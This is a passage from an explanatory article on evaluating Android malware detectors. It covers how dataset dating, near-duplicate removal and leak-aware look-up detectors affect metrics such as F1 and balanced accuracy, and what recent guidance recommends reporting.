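Chow and colleagues recreated one of the datasets in 2025 from apps in the AndroZoo collection with code dates between 2014 and 2018. They then recreated it using only the apps that AndroZoo already held in 2019. For 2017 and 2018, the first version had more test malware from families in the training data, because more apps with those dates had entered the collection since 2019.

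They recommend using the date a market published the app. The date an app was first submitted to VirusTotal is a poor substitute, because it matched the month of publication on Google Play for only a small share of apps. They also warn that a single cut-off date may give a good result by chance. An auditor can check for this by repeating the test with several cut-offs.

### How removal changes F1

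Removing copies can lower F1 even if the detector does equally well on the samples that remain. In this invented example, it always catches 80% of the malware and flags 1% of the benign samples:

| Test set | Malicious | Benign | Caught | False alarms | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 1,000 | 9,000 | 800 | 90 | 0.847 | 0.895 |
| Mostly malware removed | 300 | 8,700 | 240 | 87 | 0.766 | 0.895 |
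| Mostly benign samples removed | 900 | 4,500 | 720 | 45 | 0.865 | 0.895 |

F1 changes because the ratio of false alarms to attacks caught changes. Balanced accuracy stays the same, so Liu and colleagues report it too.

Changing the proportion of malware in a test set can greatly change F1. Pendlebury and colleagues trained DREBIN on data that were 90% malware, then removed benign apps from the test set at random. With the same detector and the same malware, F1 rose from 0.45 when malware made up 10% of the test set to 0.94 when it made up 90%.

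An auditor can separate the effect of worse detection from that of the changed ratio of malicious to benign samples by applying the detection and false-positive rates from the smaller test set to the original one. Suppose removing near-duplicates eliminates most of the malware, and the detector in the example catches only 60% of what remains. F1 on the smaller test set is then 0.635. At the same rates, F1 on the original 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign samples would be 0.710. Of the total drop of 0.212, 0.137 comes from worse detection and 0.075 from the changed ratio.

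Balanced accuracy can fall only slightly when false alarms increase sharply. If the false-positive rate in the full test set rose from 1% to 5%, balanced accuracy would fall by only 2 points, but false alarms would rise from 90 to 450. The auditor should therefore also report the false-positive and false-negative rates.

Removing copies can also change the mix of families in the test set. When Larson and Leach removed them from the malware-image benchmark MaleVis, the largest class's share of the test set rose from 12.9% to 29.4%. A few families in MaleVis and Malimg had no test images left. To allow for such changes, they also averaged F1 across classes, counting each class equally. On Virus-MNIST, accuracy fell by 5 points but this average fell by 15, so performance on some of the smaller classes fell much more than overall accuracy did.

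### Looking up the copies instead of deleting them

Liu and colleagues also tested what they call a leak-aware detector, which makes it possible to keep the copies without giving the model credit for them. If an app closely matches any training apps, the detector gives it the label that most of those training apps have. Otherwise, the model classifies it. This roughly imitates a system in which signatures detect known malware and a model classifies the rest.

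On the full test data, the graph neural network with the look-up did better than the random forest, whether or not the random forest also had it. When neither model had the look-up, the random forest did better. A practitioner who can recognise known apps by other means may therefore do better with the model that scores lower on its own.

Comparing the two leak-aware detectors adds little new evidence. Both use the same look-up, so they agree on every matched app and can differ only on the unmatched apps, where the graph network had already done better in seven of the eight test sets.

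The graph network's advantage over the random forest alone is more informative, but it can't hold for F1 in every test set. In the first, the graph network missed 37 unmatched malicious apps and raised about 70 false alarms on unmatched benign ones. Even with a perfect look-up for the matched apps, it would have caught 443 of the 480 malicious apps, for an F1 of 0.892, compared with 0.913 for the random forest alone. Its balanced accuracy could still have been higher, at up to 0.957 compared with the random forest's 0.921.

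### What the look-up costs

A look-up repeats every mistake in the stored labels. If somebody labelled a malicious app "benign" and it is the only match, the detector will let through every later copy. A trained model might have caught those copies because they resemble other malware. But correcting the stored label fixes the error for all the copies, without retraining.

Matches with opposite labels are harder to handle. If a group of matching apps contains seven benign apps and three malicious ones, a majority vote labels every new member benign, including the malicious ones. A tie needs a separate rule. It would be safer to send any app with conflicting matches to an analyst or to a tool that uses other features.

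The look-up also isn't fully independent of the model. Liu and colleagues counted some apps as matches based only on the graph network's own embeddings. A signature system wouldn't find these matches, and they may not all be copies.

Finally, the system has to store and search the features and embeddings of all its training apps. Liu and colleagues say that this is inefficient and that they meant the detector only as a measuring tool.

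### What recent guidance recommends

In October 2026, Larson and Leach recommended that researchers remove duplicates based on the input the model receives, and publish the duplication rates next to the accuracy. Chow and colleagues focus on how researchers assemble a dataset. They found that 95% of the Android malware datasets they surveyed broke at least three of their recommendations, which cover dates, app markets, labelling thresholds, dataset size and lucky splits.

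A study can follow all of these recommendations if it reports more than one score. The main score can come from a full test set, split by date and with a realistic share of malware. This score is useful to readers who care about rebuilt malware. For readers who care about new attacks, the study can also report results with near-duplicates removed, along with the number of malicious and benign samples left and both error rates.
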